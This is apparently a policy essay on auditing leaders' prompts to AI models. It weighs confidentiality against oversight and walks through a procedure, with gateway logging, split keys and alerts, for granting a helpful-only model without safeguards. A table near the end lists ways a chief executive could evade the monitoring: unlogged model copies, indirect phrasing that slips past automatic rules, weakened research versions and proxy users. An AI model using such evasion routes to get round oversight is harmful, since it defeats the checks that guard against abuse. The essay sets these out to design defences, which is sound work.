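Presidents claim executive privilege, a right to keep some communications confidential, because advisers may not speak frankly if they expect others to read their words. Similarly, a prime minister deciding whether to go to war should be able to ask an AI model a foolish question or explore an option she will reject. If she fears that an auditor will quote her queries, she may not ask, and may decide with worse information.

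In 1974, Richard Nixon tried to withhold recordings of his White House conversations from a criminal trial. The Supreme Court accepted the need for candour but ordered him to hand the recordings to a judge, who would listen in private and separate out the relevant parts. In 1977 it upheld a law that let government archivists screen Nixon's 880 tapes and about 42 million pages of documents. The justices considered this a limited intrusion, partly because archivists had a good record of keeping secrets. These rulings suggest that a few discreet reviewers could see a leader's prompts without destroying confidentiality.

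The argument for privilege is also weaker when the adviser is a model. A human aide may soften unwelcome advice to protect their career, but a model has no career. Review could still embarrass the leader, which is a real but smaller harm.

Nixon's tapes do support the objection in another way. No later president is known to have recorded his conversations on the same scale, presumably because of what happened to Nixon. Leaders may likewise avoid a model if others can read its logs. The audit would still do some good if they turned to human advisers, who can refuse or testify. But if they switched to an open-weight model on a private computer, the problem would continue where auditors couldn't see it.

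Reviewers can reduce the harm to candour by reading less of leaders' exchanges with AI models. They could routinely see which model a leader used, whether its safeguards were on, how many agents it started and which databases those agents opened. The text of the exchanges could stay sealed unless these records or an automated check gave reviewers a reason to open it. A leader's question about whether a war is wise would then normally stay private, but using 10,000 agents to research one journalist would give reviewers a reason to read the text.

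### A target for spies and blackmailers

A foreign government that obtained leaders' prompts would learn what those leaders feared, planned and did not understand. Governments have failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. In 2024 American officials found Chinese hackers inside several telephone networks, and the hackers had reportedly reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

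That history is a very good argument against a single national database of leaders' prompts, but a weaker one against reviewing logs where they are already kept. The provider or the department usually has to store some of this text whether or not an auditor can see it. Each organisation can keep its own encrypted log, divide the keys among several people, and give outsiders only fingerprints. This makes an audit slower, and a court that wanted a whole government's records would have to approach each department separately, but the delay seems worth accepting for logs this sensitive.

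Reviewers could misuse what they learn. J. Edgar Hoover kept secret files on politicians for decades, and many feared what he might do with them. An auditor who learned that a minister had asked a chatbot about an embarrassing illness could blackmail her, and an opposition politician could leak the same prompt and justify it as holding her to account.

One protection is to fix in advance what reviewers may look for. They could check for requests about political opponents, journalists, judges and investigators, but would have no authority to look for anything merely embarrassing. Software could select the entries, a first reader could remove unrelated personal material, and the system could log every entry the reviewers opened. Because reviewers who read a leader's prompts are also privileged users, someone else should audit that log.

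Requiring politicians from both parties to agree before anyone opens a log entry would prevent a partisan search, but it would also give the leader's own party a veto. A better rule might require approval from a judge and either party. The opposition could then start an inquiry, but only if it persuaded a judge that it had a reason. The judge would still have to resist political pressure, and a determined member could leak whatever the inquiry found.

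### Could a president control all the reviewers?

Under unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power. The Supreme Court moved closer to this view in its June 2026 ruling on independent agencies. A president who accepts the theory could claim the right to direct or dismiss any reviewer inside the executive branch.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI could make this legal claim a practical reality. The federal government has about two million civilian employees, and no president can supervise them all. Officials interpret orders, delay them and occasionally refuse them. AI systems could apply a president's wishes to far more decisions, with fewer officials involved. If Rozenshtein is right, a president would find internal reviewers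 easier to control while also depending less on the staff who might have objected.

Congress could place the reviewer outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could employ staff with security clearances to read logs and report on them. But it probably could not order an agency to switch a model off. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give executive powers to the head of that office, because Congress can remove him. Judges could order a shutdown if Congress passed a law requiring their approval for defined uses, such as running a helpful-only model on information about Americans.

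Congress also controls spending, so it could refuse to fund any model that lacks a log congressional auditors can read. A president might object that this interferes with his control of national security, and the courts would have to decide. But refusing to fund a purchase is a much more familiar use of congressional power than telling a president whom he may dismiss.

### A request for a helpful-only model

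Suppose the chief executive of an American AI company asks for a helpful-only model for two weeks. She says a defence agency has hired the company to find out how an attacker might use AI to disable a city's water supply. The company's ordinary model refuses to plan the attack, and the project is classified. Governments do need such work, so a rule that simply banned the request would be a bad one. A reasonable procedure might go like this:

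1. **Request.** The chief executive enters the contract number, the purpose, the users' names, the end date and the number of agents. The system logs the form before anyone decides on it, so a refused request also leaves a record.
2. **Check.** The company's security officer contacts the agency official responsible for the contract, using details from the government rather than from the chief executive. The official confirms that the project exists and that it needs a model without safeguards.
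3. **Approval.** The head of security and a director with a security clearance must both agree. The chief executive cannot approve her own request or choose which director decides.
4. **Access.** The model runs on the agency's classified network, behind a gateway that logs each prompt before the model answers. Nobody involved in the project receives a copy of the weights, and access ends automatically after 14 days. The embedded evaluators get a daily fingerprint and the number of entries, which contain no secrets.
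5. **Alert.** The first 40 prompts are about pumps and valves. On the ninth day the chief executive asks which senators on the committee that oversees the company's contracts could lose their next primary, and how to fund their opponents discreetly. An automatic rule picks out the senators' names, and an AI reviewer finds no connection with water. The gateway suspends her access and alerts the director and the agency's inspector general. The alert gives the entry's number and the rule it triggered, but not the text.
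6. **Reading.** The director and the inspector general each supply a key. Together they can open prompt 41 and the conversation needed to understand it, while the other prompts stay sealed. They then ask the chief executive to explain.
7. **Decision.** If the agency had also commissioned a test of election interference, the contract should mention it, and they can restore her access. If it had not, the board decides what to do about the chief executive, and the inspector general reports to Congress.

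The embedded evaluators may lack clearance for this project and so may never learn what the chief executive asked, but they can still confirm that the log has 41 entries and that nobody has altered them. Most of the directors will be in the same position. American rules require a company doing classified work to have a cleared security officer, but let it formally exclude other directors from access to classified information. The board could therefore have to rely on one member's account when judging the chief executive.

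The chain also depends on the chief executive in several less obvious ways.

| Weak point | What the chief executive could do | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Head of security | Threaten dismissal or offer promotion | Require the board committee's consent to dismiss |
| Cleared director | Get a friend appointed to the role | Let the independent directors choose |
| Gateway | Order engineers to set up an unlogged copy | Have evaluators compare running models with monitored ones |
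| Definition of "helpful-only" | Use a research version with weakened safeguards | Restrict every unreleased version until someone has tested it |
| Automatic rules | Describe the senators without naming them | Open a few entries at random |
| User's name | Have an engineer on the project type the question | Make users record who wanted the answer |

Most of these remedies work only if the board is willing to oppose the chief executive. If she controls a majority of the votes, she can replace the directors, so the company's internal procedure constrains her only if she chooses to follow it.

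The case is hardest if the agency's head is the chief executive's ally. He could have an official confirm a nonexistent project, classify it so that the evaluators see nothing, and ask the president to remove the inspector general. The cleared director might then be the only independent person who knew about the request. A law could require the gateway to notify Congress's intelligence committees within 48 hours whenever a company or agency gives a leader a model without safeguards. The notice could omit the prompts and give only the names, the contract number and the end date. Neither the chief executive nor her ally could withdraw it, and a cleared committee member could ask the agency to produce the contract.
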